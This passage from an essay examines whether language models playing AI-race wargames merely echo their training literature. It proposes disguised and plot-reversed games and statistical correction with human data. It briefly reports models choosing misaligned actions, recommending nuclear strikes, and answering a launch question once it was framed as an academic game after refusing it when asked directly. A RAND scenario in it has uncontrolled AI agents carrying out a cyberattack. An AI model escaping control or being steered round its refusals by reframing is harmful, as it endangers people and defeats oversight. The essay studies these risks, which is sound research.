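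The distinction is sound, but their evidence for it is weak. Each subject had only about 17 questions, and the rewritten questions may have been harder or less clear. GPT-4o, which wrote them, did 8.9 points better on its own paraphrases than on the originals. The main example of distributed memorisation is DeepSeek-R1, which often produced something close to a missing answer option but never its exact words. It also never restored a missing word in the questions, while the other five models did so at least half the time. Its accuracy on the original questions was 29%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Some fault in how the researchers collected its answers seems at least as likely to explain these results as an unusual kind of memory. Luo and colleagues' overlapping scores are better evidence that a model can learn from a text without storing its wording.

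Renaming the companies and rewriting the briefing is therefore a weak test for race games. It would catch a player that recites *AI 2027*, but not one that has learned from hundreds of articles that companies that fall behind cut corners, because that player would behave the same way in the disguised game.

### Predicting results that came out later

Language models have done well on some held-out material. Luo and colleagues built a test called BrainBench from 200 abstracts published in 2023. They wrote a second version of each abstract with a different finding, then asked language models and human neuroscientists to pick the real one. The models averaged 81.4% and the neuroscientists 63.4%. To check whether earlier drafts had leaked into the training data, the researchers compared papers from early and late 2023. The models did no better on the early ones.

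*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) ran a similar test in economics, using 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments, which test an intervention on people in their ordinary lives. For each conclusion, a model chose between the real finding, its opposite and no relationship. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Its training text supposedly ended in October 2023, yet it did better on papers published in 2024 than on those from any earlier year.

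This is fairly good evidence against simple recall. However, economists often circulate papers for years before publishing them in a journal, so many of the 2024 results could have been online before the cutoff. The model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so asking it again seldom helped.

*Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2024), an earlier study of 15 field experiments, tested GPT-4 Turbo in two roles. As an outside observer choosing from a list of conclusions, the model picked the right one 66% of the time. When it played the participants and the researchers compared the simulated behaviour with the published findings, the simulation succeeded only 47.9% of the time. The study is small, but it suggests that a model may know how people behave without behaving that way itself when it plays a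 participant, as it does in race games.

These successes also depend on what the models had read. Neuroscience journals are full of measured results, so a model that learns their general patterns learns something about brains. The literature on AI races contains theories, forecasts and stories, but hardly any results. The same ability to learn patterns therefore lets a model predict what people will write about AI races.

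### New facts, old plot

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) ran into this problem early, in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, first released in 2022. They used GPT-3 models to repeat Stanley Milgram's experiment of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter ordered people to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake. Of Milgram's 40 participants, 26 went on to the end, as did 75 of the 100 simulated participants.

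The models' training data almost certainly included accounts of Milgram's experiment, so the researchers invented a new one that no existing text described. The subject watches a sleepy driver and is told to press a button that briefly submerges her in water whenever she drives dangerously. Again, 75 of 100 simulated subjects obeyed to the end.

The facts were new, but nearly everything else came from Milgram. The punishments followed the same schedule, and the experimenter urged reluctant subjects on in much the same way. After the twentieth punishment, the driver pulls over and honks her horn, just as Milgram's victim started pounding on the wall at that point. Aher and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance, and reasonably say that some of it is unavoidable when testing whether the result holds in a new setting. But a model that knew the story of Milgram's experiment could follow it in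 the new one, so the matching totals are as good evidence for that as for a real tendency of people to obey. No people took part in the driver experiment, so there was no human result to compare the simulation with.

A new AI race scenario has the same problem. Suppose a designer writes one next month about two invented companies in two invented countries. A new kind of chip appears, someone leaks a memo, and the smaller company is four weeks behind. The scenario passes every test for leaked text because it isn't in any model's training data. But every model's training data includes stories about a leader who fears losing its lead, a safety team that wants more time, a government that reacts late and a rival that steals what it can't build. Testing with scenarios written after the training cutoff rules out recall of the scenario itself, but not the influence of these familiar stories, the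 narrative prior.

The arithmetic of the circular check shows that held-out scenarios may help little. If the chance of an echo is 0.8, one race by a simulated player multiplies the odds that the race model is right by 1.14. Suppose a quarter of that chance comes from recall of particular texts and the rest from familiar plots and theories. A held-out scenario then lowers the chance of an echo to 0.6. The player races with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 if the race model is right and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 if it is wrong, so a race now multiplies the odds by 1.35. That raises the probability of the race model from 50% to 57.5%. A player that could not echo would raise it to 80%. The split between recall and plot is a guess, but a cutoff date could solve the problem only if recall accounted for nearly all of the echo.

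Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets language models play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and then move their forces simultaneously. They claim that the game is too open-ended for a model to succeed by matching familiar patterns or recalling its training text. They are right that nobody can memorise a winning sequence of moves when six other players are free to respond, but a model can still take its habits from training text.

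In Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games, the models often ordered their armies to hold still, which wastes a turn. The researchers suggest that the training text may have contained too little about Diplomacy strategy. If so, training text does shape play. They then rewrote the instructions three times in increasingly aggressive language. The share of hold orders from one small model, Mistral-Small, fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Another small model, Devstral-Small, won nine games out of ten with the final wording, compared with three before. If so many moves depend on the tone of the prompt, an open-ended game does little to stop models from repeating what they have read. League and Dawson's Napoleonic games were also open-ended, and France always invaded Russia in them.

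One could test the claim by having a model play Diplomacy on the standard board and on a redrawn one. Enthusiasts have written about Diplomacy openings for decades. A model that plays the recommended openings on both boards, even though they make no sense on the redrawn one, is following what it has read. If its openings change to suit the new borders, it is probably working them out.

### One dilemma in thousands of stories

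Telling the same game through a different story removes the words and names that bring a plot to mind. Robinson and Burden (2025) did this on a large scale in *Framing the Game*, using a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does.

They had a language model write the stories. It varied the topic, whether the other party was an ally, an enemy or neutral, and whether the characters were real or imaginary. With ten topics and 100 stories for each combination, this made about 6,000 stories. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B read each one and chose between option A and option B. The prompt told them to consider only the situation in front of them and not any future dealings. They cooperated at very different rates depending on the topic:

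| Topic | Llama | Claude | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global politics, 21st century | 75% | 74% | 70% |
| Global politics, 5th century | 41% | 50% | 58% |
| US business | 30% | 38% | 43% |
| Sporting events | 26% | 44% | 50% |

Allies also got more cooperation than enemies. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44%.

GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time on average whether the characters were real or imaginary, but the difference was large on some topics. In stories about allies in the fifth century, it cooperated 98% of the time when the characters were historical and 37% when they were imaginary. The other two models showed a similar drop. Perhaps the models had memorized how particular alliances turned out, though Robinson and Burden don't identify the cause. A researcher who tried only one real scenario and one imaginary one could have found no difference or a very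 large one, depending on the topic.

The models' choices varied just as much between stories when they named the prisoner's dilemma in their reasoning as when they did not. Each story appeared twice, once with cooperation as option A and once as option B, and the swap changed the choice in 15% of cases for Llama and Claude and 21% for GPT-4o. The letter codes in the eight versions of the Safe/Unsafe race also affected choices.

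These differences are not all signs of a narrative prior, because the stories never state the payoffs in numbers. In one story, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan terms. If both are strict, they have moderate success. If only one is flexible, it gains a short-term boost to its reputation or influence, and the other is frustrated. If both are flexible, both struggle. A player could reasonably prefer moderate success to a short-term boost, and would then do best to be strict with a strict partner, so the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Some of the cooperation may therefore have been a reasonable response to the story.

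Robinson and Burden cite experiments in which people also cooperated more or less depending on how researchers presented a prisoner's dilemma. A model that changes its play with the story may therefore be acting as a person would, and a company's directors may also act differently if they believe they are in a race. But if a player's moves depend on the story, a researcher can't attribute them to the payoffs, which are what race models are about.

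A disguised game should therefore give the payoffs as numbers, use many stories and try both codes for the moves. The disguise still can't remove every familiar plot, because any story with characters resembles others. For example, if the game is about two shipping lines competing for a route, the player has already read about shipping lines.

### Rules under which the familiar plot loses

The designer can also keep the story and change the rules so that following the familiar plot leads to defeat. Models have trouble with such changes in other subjects. Ludwig and colleagues mention a model that could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. The second formula is no harder to calculate, but it rarely appears in writing.

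In the Safe/Unsafe race, the familiar plot is that the company that cuts corners gets ahead. To reverse it, swap the speeds, so that Safe moves a company one and a half steps and Unsafe moves it one. The briefing could explain that careful testing catches faults early, while a company that skips it loses time on repairs. Everything else stays the same, so the faster company still gets the larger share of each round's points. For nine rounds with a 10% cap on the risk of a setback, the expected points are:

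| | Usual rules | Reversed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Each player, both Safe | 59 | 59 |
| Each player, both Unsafe | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| A lone Unsafe player | 109.4 | 14.4 |
| A lone Safe player | 5.4 | 112.6 |

Whatever the rival does, Unsafe is the better choice under the usual rules and Safe is the better choice under the reversed ones. Under the reversed rules, two Unsafe players would still earn slightly more than two Safe ones, but either Unsafe player could gain 51 points by switching to Safe. A player that works from the rules will race in the usual version and take precautions in the reversed one, while a player that follows the plot will race in both.

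Under the reversed rules, a player that reasons well will choose Safe, but so will one trained to avoid anything called unsafe. Testing players under the usual rules as well separates the two, because the cautious player would still choose Safe there and lose badly.

The reversal also has to be obvious to the player. A model that misses it and treats Unsafe as the faster move will race by mistake. That is a kind of echo too, but a less interesting one than racing despite recognizing that racing loses.

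### Models that have not read the literature

The most thorough remedy is to change the training text. Developers can train a model only on text written up to a certain date, or filter out the documents that cause concern.

Ludwig and colleagues point to models by Sarkar (2024) and by He and colleagues (2025) that were trained on time-stamped text. They are interested in forecasting, where a model's predictions can reveal that its training text covered later events. In one study they describe, researchers gave Llama 2 records of company earnings calls from autumn 2019 and asked it to predict the risks ahead. It mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases.

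A model trained only on text written before 2013 could not have learned from *Racing to the Precipice*, the papers that built on it or *AI 2027*. But its training data would still include Schelling, Kahn and the history of the nuclear arms race, from which much of the later writing borrows. A 1939 cutoff would remove those as well, but the prompt would then have to explain what a computer is and why anyone would want to be the first to build one that thinks. Someone who knows the race literature would have to write that explanation, and could easily bring its assumptions back in. A model trained only on older text also has far less to learn from, so it may not be able to follow the game.

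Filtering is more selective. When Tice and colleagues removed documents about AI from the training text, their small model picked the misaligned action less often, so filtering can change a model's choices. But it is hard to decide how much to remove. A filter that removes only papers and stories about AI races leaves business journalism, in which companies rush products to market, and game theory, in which the prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Removing those too would leave a player that knows very little about how companies behave, and there would be no reason to expect its moves to resemble theirs.

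Filtering the writing on AI races out of the training data is more useful as an experiment than as a way to make better players. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model, one on ordinary text and one on the same text without that writing. Both get the same post-training, with no examples written by another model that has read the race literature, and both play the same race. Any difference beyond the variation between training runs comes from the filtered writing, so the comparison is close to a direct measurement of how much the literature shapes play. If the two copies play alike, the race literature is probably not the cause of their behavior, although more general stories about rivalry could still be.

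Doing this with a model good enough to play would be expensive. The 7-billion-parameter model that Pham and colleagues audited could not keep track of who was ahead, and Tice and colleagues' models were about the same size. At that scale, the experiment might only compare two models that can't follow the game.

### One race in three versions

Researchers can learn a good deal without retraining a model by giving it three versions of the Safe/Unsafe race, all with a 10% cap. The original is about two companies racing to develop advanced AI under the usual rules. The disguised version keeps the rules and numbers but changes the story. The plot-reversed version keeps the AI companies but swaps the speeds.

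Several details make the comparison fair:

- Every version should use neutral letters for the moves, with each letter standing for Safe in half of the races.
- Each race should have its own newly written briefing, as in Robinson and Burden's study, because a hundred races from one prompt mostly repeat one result. The disguised races should also cover many different subjects.
- Every player should face the same prepared rival, so that differences don't come from a second language model.
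- Before playing, the model should pass a test on the rules, the state of the race and the expected points, in every version.

With 100 races per version, the margin of error on the first move is at most about 10 percentage points either way. That is enough, because the explanations predict large differences:

| Original | Disguised | Plot-reversed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | The player follows the payoffs |
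| Unsafe | Mixed or Safe | Unsafe | The AI race story makes the player race |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | The player races in any competition |
| Safe | Unsafe | Safe | The AI story makes the player cautious |
| Safe | Safe | Safe | The player is cautious everywhere |

A player with the first pattern probably isn't echoing stories about AI races. It may still have learned from textbooks how to find the best reply to a rival, and its moves don't show that real companies would find or follow that reply. But a researcher could reasonably use it to work out which moves the rules of a race reward, which is how Horton and colleagues think economists should use such players.

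The second pattern is the clearest sign of a narrative prior for racing. If a player races where racing loses, and stops when the story is no longer about AI, its agreement with a race model in the original version is almost worthless as evidence. The third pattern also counts against the player, but it would come from a broader habit, perhaps learned from business writing or from theory in which competitors always defect. Changing the story can't reveal this habit, so the reversed rules are needed to detect it.

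The fourth pattern would resemble the behavior of the small model that never cut corners in the technology story but sometimes cut them in the other stories. The fifth pattern probably comes from post-training, and it would make the model a poor stand-in for people who take risks.

Real results will be less clear-cut. A model might race in 80% of the original games and 50% of the reversed ones, which would mean the rules and the story both matter. The size of each change in the racing rate shows how much each factor matters for that model. Models from different developers could also show different patterns, as they have in the ordinary race game.

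The protocol would become training text once someone published it. Robinson and Burden recommend generating new stories for every evaluation instead of reusing a fixed set, which would keep the briefings unfamiliar to later models. The reversal is harder to protect, because a later model could learn that Safe is the right answer whenever a briefing says that testing saves time. Researchers could make this less likely by drawing the speeds at random for each race, so that sometimes Safe is faster, sometimes Unsafe is faster, and sometimes the difference is too small to matter. A player could then do well only by reading the numbers.

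## Using human data to correct or bound simulated play

Disguised and plot-reversed games can show why a model races, but not whether people would race in the same position. Answering that requires data on people's decisions. Some researchers use such data to argue that simulated players resemble people closely enough to replace them, while others use it to measure the simulated players' error and correct for it.

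### Resemblance and correction

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, use the term *heuristic validation* for showing that a model's answers resemble people's in one setting, then using the model alone in related settings. The evidence might be similar averages, effects in the same direction, or transcripts that readers can't tell from human ones. None of this shows how large the model's error will be in the new settings.

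Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Cui and colleagues that simulated 156 published experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. If both figures held for one model, it would be about equally likely to produce a significant effect whether or not the effect was significant in people, so its significant results would be almost no evidence about how people behave.

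*Statistical calibration* treats the model as a cheap but biased source of information. The researcher collects human and simulated decisions on the same *shared cases*, works out the average gap between them, and adds that gap to the average of a much larger set of simulated decisions:

corrected rate = simulated average over N cases + (human average − simulated average on n shared cases)

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions in a race game and picks Unsafe in 78% of them. On 100 cases given to both people and the model, people pick Unsafe 56% of the time and the model 80%. The model's rate on those cases is 24 points above the human rate, so the corrected rate is 78 − 24 = 54%.

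The correction also handles the simplest kind of echo, a model that always races. If the model had picked Unsafe every time, its average would be 100% in both sets and the gap would be −44 points. The corrected rate would then be 56%, the human average, so the simulated games would add nothing to the estimate, however many were run.

### When the correction makes things worse

The corrected estimate of 54% may be no more accurate than the 56% from the 100 human decisions alone. It is lower because the model picked Unsafe slightly more often on the shared cases (80%) than overall (78%). If the model and people tend to race in the same situations, people would probably also race a little less across all the cases than on the shared ones. If the model's choices are unrelated to people's, the 2-point difference is just noise.

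The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance in the sample. For 100 human decisions at 56%, it is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 100), or about 5.0 points. For the model's average on the shared cases, it is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100), or 4.0 points. If the human and model decisions are unrelated case by case, the corrected estimate has a standard error of √(5.0² + 4.0²), or about 6.4 points. The 10,000 simulated decisions add almost nothing to this error, but they don't reduce it. The researcher would get about the same standard error from 60 human decisions without the model.

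She can avoid this loss by multiplying the 2-point adjustment by a weight, λ:

corrected rate = 56 − λ × (80 − 78)

At λ = 1 the estimate uses the full correction, and at λ = 0 it is the human average. *Prediction-powered inference*, the method Hullman and colleagues describe, chooses the λ that gives the smallest standard error. The best λ depends on the correlation between the model's decisions and people's, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always agree.

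| Correlation, case by case | Standard error, full correction | Best weight | Standard error, best weight | Equivalent human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 points | 0 | 5.0 points | 100 |
| 0.3 | 5.4 points | 0.37 | 4.7 points | 110 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 points | 0.61 | 4.3 points | 133 |

With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human decisions alone. But the researcher has to estimate the weight from the same 100 cases, so this guarantee is only approximate in small samples. The possible gain is also limited. If people choose Unsafe 56% of the time and the model 80%, the correlation between their individual choices can't exceed about 0.56. Even at that correlation, the 10,000 simulated decisions would add only as much precision as about 46 more human decisions.

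The gains so far have been smaller than that. Hullman and colleagues report a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The simulated decisions were worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another study, starting from 100 human survey responses, gained up to 14%. Better models may help, but people are hard to predict, and the same person often answers the same question differently on another day.

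Hullman and colleagues reasonably ask whether researchers with enough human data to measure the model's bias still need the model. At the rates Fernández Domingos and Han paid, thirteen more volunteers would cost about £40. Correcting the model is more attractive when each human decision is expensive, as with senior officials, but researchers then have fewer cases decided by both people and the model from which to estimate the bias.

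### Conditions that race games easily break

The 10,000 cases and the 100 shared ones must come from the same source. This is hard in a race game, because every position after the first round depends on earlier moves. If two simulated companies race from the start, both will be reckless in most later positions, which may be rare when people play. A researcher could instead write a large set of positions in advance, each with a cap on risk, a record of past moves and a gap between the companies, then draw 100 at random for people and have the model decide in all of them. Each of the 100 should go to a different person, because choices by the same person are not independent.

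The model also must not have learned from the shared cases, though this is less demanding than the no-leakage condition for replacing people altogether. A model trained on these people's published answers would be more accurate on the shared cases than on other cases, so the correction would be too small.

A correction for the average doesn't correct the effect of a change in the rules, which is usually what a race model predicts. Gemini 3 Flash played Unsafe more often than people did, by about 17 points on average across the three caps. Subtracting this average gap from its rate at each cap gives:

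| | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap | Fall from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, from the second round | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | 46.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minus the average gap | 83.3% | 55.6% | 37.2% | 46.1 points |

The average is now right, but the fall is still six times as large as for people, because the model's error depends on the cap. To correct the fall, the researcher needs to measure the gap separately at each cap, using shared cases.

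High accuracy doesn't solve this problem. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model predicted 90% of human labels correctly. When the researchers used its predictions in place of the human labels in a regression, the estimated effect was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

### Games that people have already played

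Port of Mars is a game in which five settlers share a base on Mars. Each round, they divide their time between maintaining the base and earning points for themselves. They can also claim "dirty" cards, which earn points but damage the base. The game ends if the base fails. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash play all five settlers. The researchers chose this game partly because little has been written about it, so the model was less likely to repeat known strategies.

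Slumbers and colleagues could run two of the four usual tests of whether simulated people are faithful to real ones. In the first, players behaved as their personas implied, with selfish players spending about a fifth as much time on the base as cooperative ones. In the second, the researchers gave players descriptions of four cultural outlooks that Janssen and others had measured in people who played the original game. The simulated groups ranked in the same order as the human groups in how often they claimed dirty cards, but matched them less well on points. Time spent on the base didn't match at all. It ranged from 13 to 34 units across the simulated groups, but only from 47.5 to 52.5 across the human groups, which didn't differ significantly from each other.

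The risk personas in the Safe/Unsafe race had the same fault. Slumbers and colleagues nonetheless tested the effects of leadership and communication, assuming the simulation was faithful. Both tests depend heavily on how much time players spend on the base, and on that measure the simulation was least like people. The base survived in 81% of games when players could hold meetings and 71% when they could not. Research with people has long found that talking helps groups cooperate, so the model may be following that finding even in an unfamiliar game.

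RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs games that are closer to an AI race, and some of the players have held the relevant jobs. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of one of its Day After AGI exercises. In each, ten or more people play the senior officials who advise the President on national security. In the scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide.

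The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they treated the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, so some looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure.

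Researchers could give language models briefings that differ only in who was responsible. A model that confronted China regardless of who was responsible would be following a story about rivalry rather than the facts of the scenario.

The four runs can't yet supply the numbers for a statistical correction. The report describes what players discussed, not how many chose each option. The designers changed the scenario slightly between runs and are waiting for more runs before they analyze trends. Even a simple count would be very uncertain. If two of the four runs chose an option, the estimated share has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the others were analysts, many of whom presumably knew the arguments about AI races, as most players of Intelligence Rising did. Players also represented offices without imitating the real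 people who have held them, so the results don't predict what a particular administration would do.

### Where there is nothing to correct with

A corrected estimate describes people like those who played the same cases as the model, such as paid volunteers or former officials in a game. Nobody has a random sample of decisions by heads of state in a real AI race, so the gap between their decisions and the model's can't be measured.

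One could instead bound the answer by assuming that the model's error is no larger than it was in games people have played. Suppose Gemini 3 Flash plays a government and races in 70% of the games. In the Safe/Unsafe race with a 10% cap, its rate was 36 points above people's. If its error could be that large in either direction, the true rate is between 34% and 100%, a range too wide to be much use.

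Even this range is optimistic. Within one game, changing only the cap moved the model's error from 36 points too high to about 2 points too low. Replacing volunteers playing for £2 with presidents deciding about national security could change the error far more. Former officials could narrow the range for some questions, such as what staff would recommend. For a real leader's final decision, any bound rests on a judgement about how much leaders differ from the players, and more simulated games can't replace that judgement.

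### Uses that need no claim about people

Simulated play is more reliable when someone can check the result without trusting the player, for example against the game's rules. *Age of LLM* (2026) had language models play a two-player strategy game with nuclear weapons, and losing models did not launch a counterattack. The researchers first described this as a failure of deterrence, but withdrew that interpretation when they found that the play had exposed a fault in the game. The early-warning signal had never fired, so the losing player had no way of knowing that it needed to respond.

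The same approach could test a proposed agreement between AI companies. The drafters could have thousands of simulated companies look for ways to race without breaking its terms, and a lawyer could check each loophole against the text. A confirmed loophole is real even if the player got the idea from *AI 2027*. Finding no loopholes would be weak evidence that none exist, since all the players may miss the same ones.

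Researchers can also use simulated players to find hypotheses to test on people, which Hullman and colleagues call *simulate-then-validate*. The method depends on the model raising few false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 possible effects are real. If a model flags 80% of the real effects and 20% of the others, the researcher has 26 to test, and 8 of them, about one in three, are real. If it flags 83% of the others, as the worst model in Cui and colleagues' study did, she has about 83 to test and only about one in ten is real, no better than choosing at random. In a separate set of simulated social situations, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects. For AI races, the hypotheses most worth testing this way are therefore those that predict large effects.

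Planners facing deep uncertainty sometimes use *exploratory modelling*, in which they run a model under many assumptions to see where a plan fails, without first deciding which assumptions are most likely. Simulated players could add situations that the planners had not considered. In the RAND scenario, they might suggest that an ally's test had gone wrong or that an employee had released the agents. The planners would have to judge whether each idea was plausible, and they should not treat how often it came up as its probability. Players that follow familiar plots will keep proposing similar situations, so it helps to ask for ones unlike those already on the list.

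When researchers study the models themselves, the models' repetition of earlier writing is part of what they want to measure. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of a conflict between two invented countries and asked each, as an adviser, to choose how much pressure to apply, from nothing to a nuclear launch. Only the language of the prompt varied. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine made a choice when the question was a move in an academic game. A government that tested a model only with direct questions could therefore miss how it behaves in a planning exercise.

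*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) applied the same approach to rules. Three AI agents played a simple game under each of five rules about who bears the consequences of a failure, so the researchers could attribute changes in behaviour to the rule. They limit their findings to the seven model versions they tested and say that newer versions need new tests. This limit is reasonable for a company deciding how to deploy AI agents, but it would be much more serious for a claim about how states respond to treaties.

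### Should simulated wargames inform decisions?

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Matlin thinks ordinary benchmarks can't supply that evidence, and that for now open-ended wargames should be used to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions.

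Matlin's main concern is that in these games a language model can decide both what an actor tries and what happens as a result. He names five failure modes, and all of them could occur in an AI race game:

| Failure mode | Possible example in an AI race game |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | Officials who already want to race present a simulation as independent support |
| Adjudication opacity | The umpire decides that a theft of model weights succeeded, and nobody can check why |
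| Role collapse | The American and Chinese players start to sound like the same helpful assistant |
| Escalation-through-adjudication | The umpire turns a limited export ban into a military crisis |
| Failure of strategic imagination | No player suggests anything outside the usual story, such as a joint project |

A fixed menu with published rules removes the language-model umpire and so avoids two of these problems. It doesn't prevent decision laundering, which depends on how officials use the result. Matlin's standard is right for any game offered as a forecast of what governments will do, but no game about an AI race could meet it today because there is no human evidence to compare it with. The standard seems too strict for games used to find loopholes, because a lawyer can check the loopholes directly and the safety of the simulation hardly matters.

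The strongest case for using simulated games more widely is that officials now rely on intuition, history and a few human wargames, while simulations can be run hundreds of times with one condition varied at a time. League and Dawson favour controlled runs with calibrated AI players for this reason. Payne thinks simulation could become a powerful way to explore crises if researchers can establish where models reason like people and where they don't. An AI player whose errors researchers have measured could supplement a single human game, even if it couldn't replace it.

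This is a good argument for building the human comparison sets, but not for relying on simulated players before those sets exist. Cheap simulated runs with an unknown bias can easily be worse than one human game, because their consistency makes them look more reliable than they are. Cohen (2026) is more sceptical still, arguing in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model able to mirror people's decisions in a wargame would not capture how weird people are.

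Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes an American army corps testing AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners, and NATO staff using AI to help write exercise material. The article warns that invented events could lose the labels that mark them as fictional. One AI assistant might summarise a fictional missile strike, a second might turn the summary into a briefing, and a third might find the briefing and recommend a response. An officer would then see three reports that agree, all based on one invented event. Something similar happened without AI in November 1979, when the American air-defence headquarters sent out a recorded attack scenario by mistake and fighter aircraft took off. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes.
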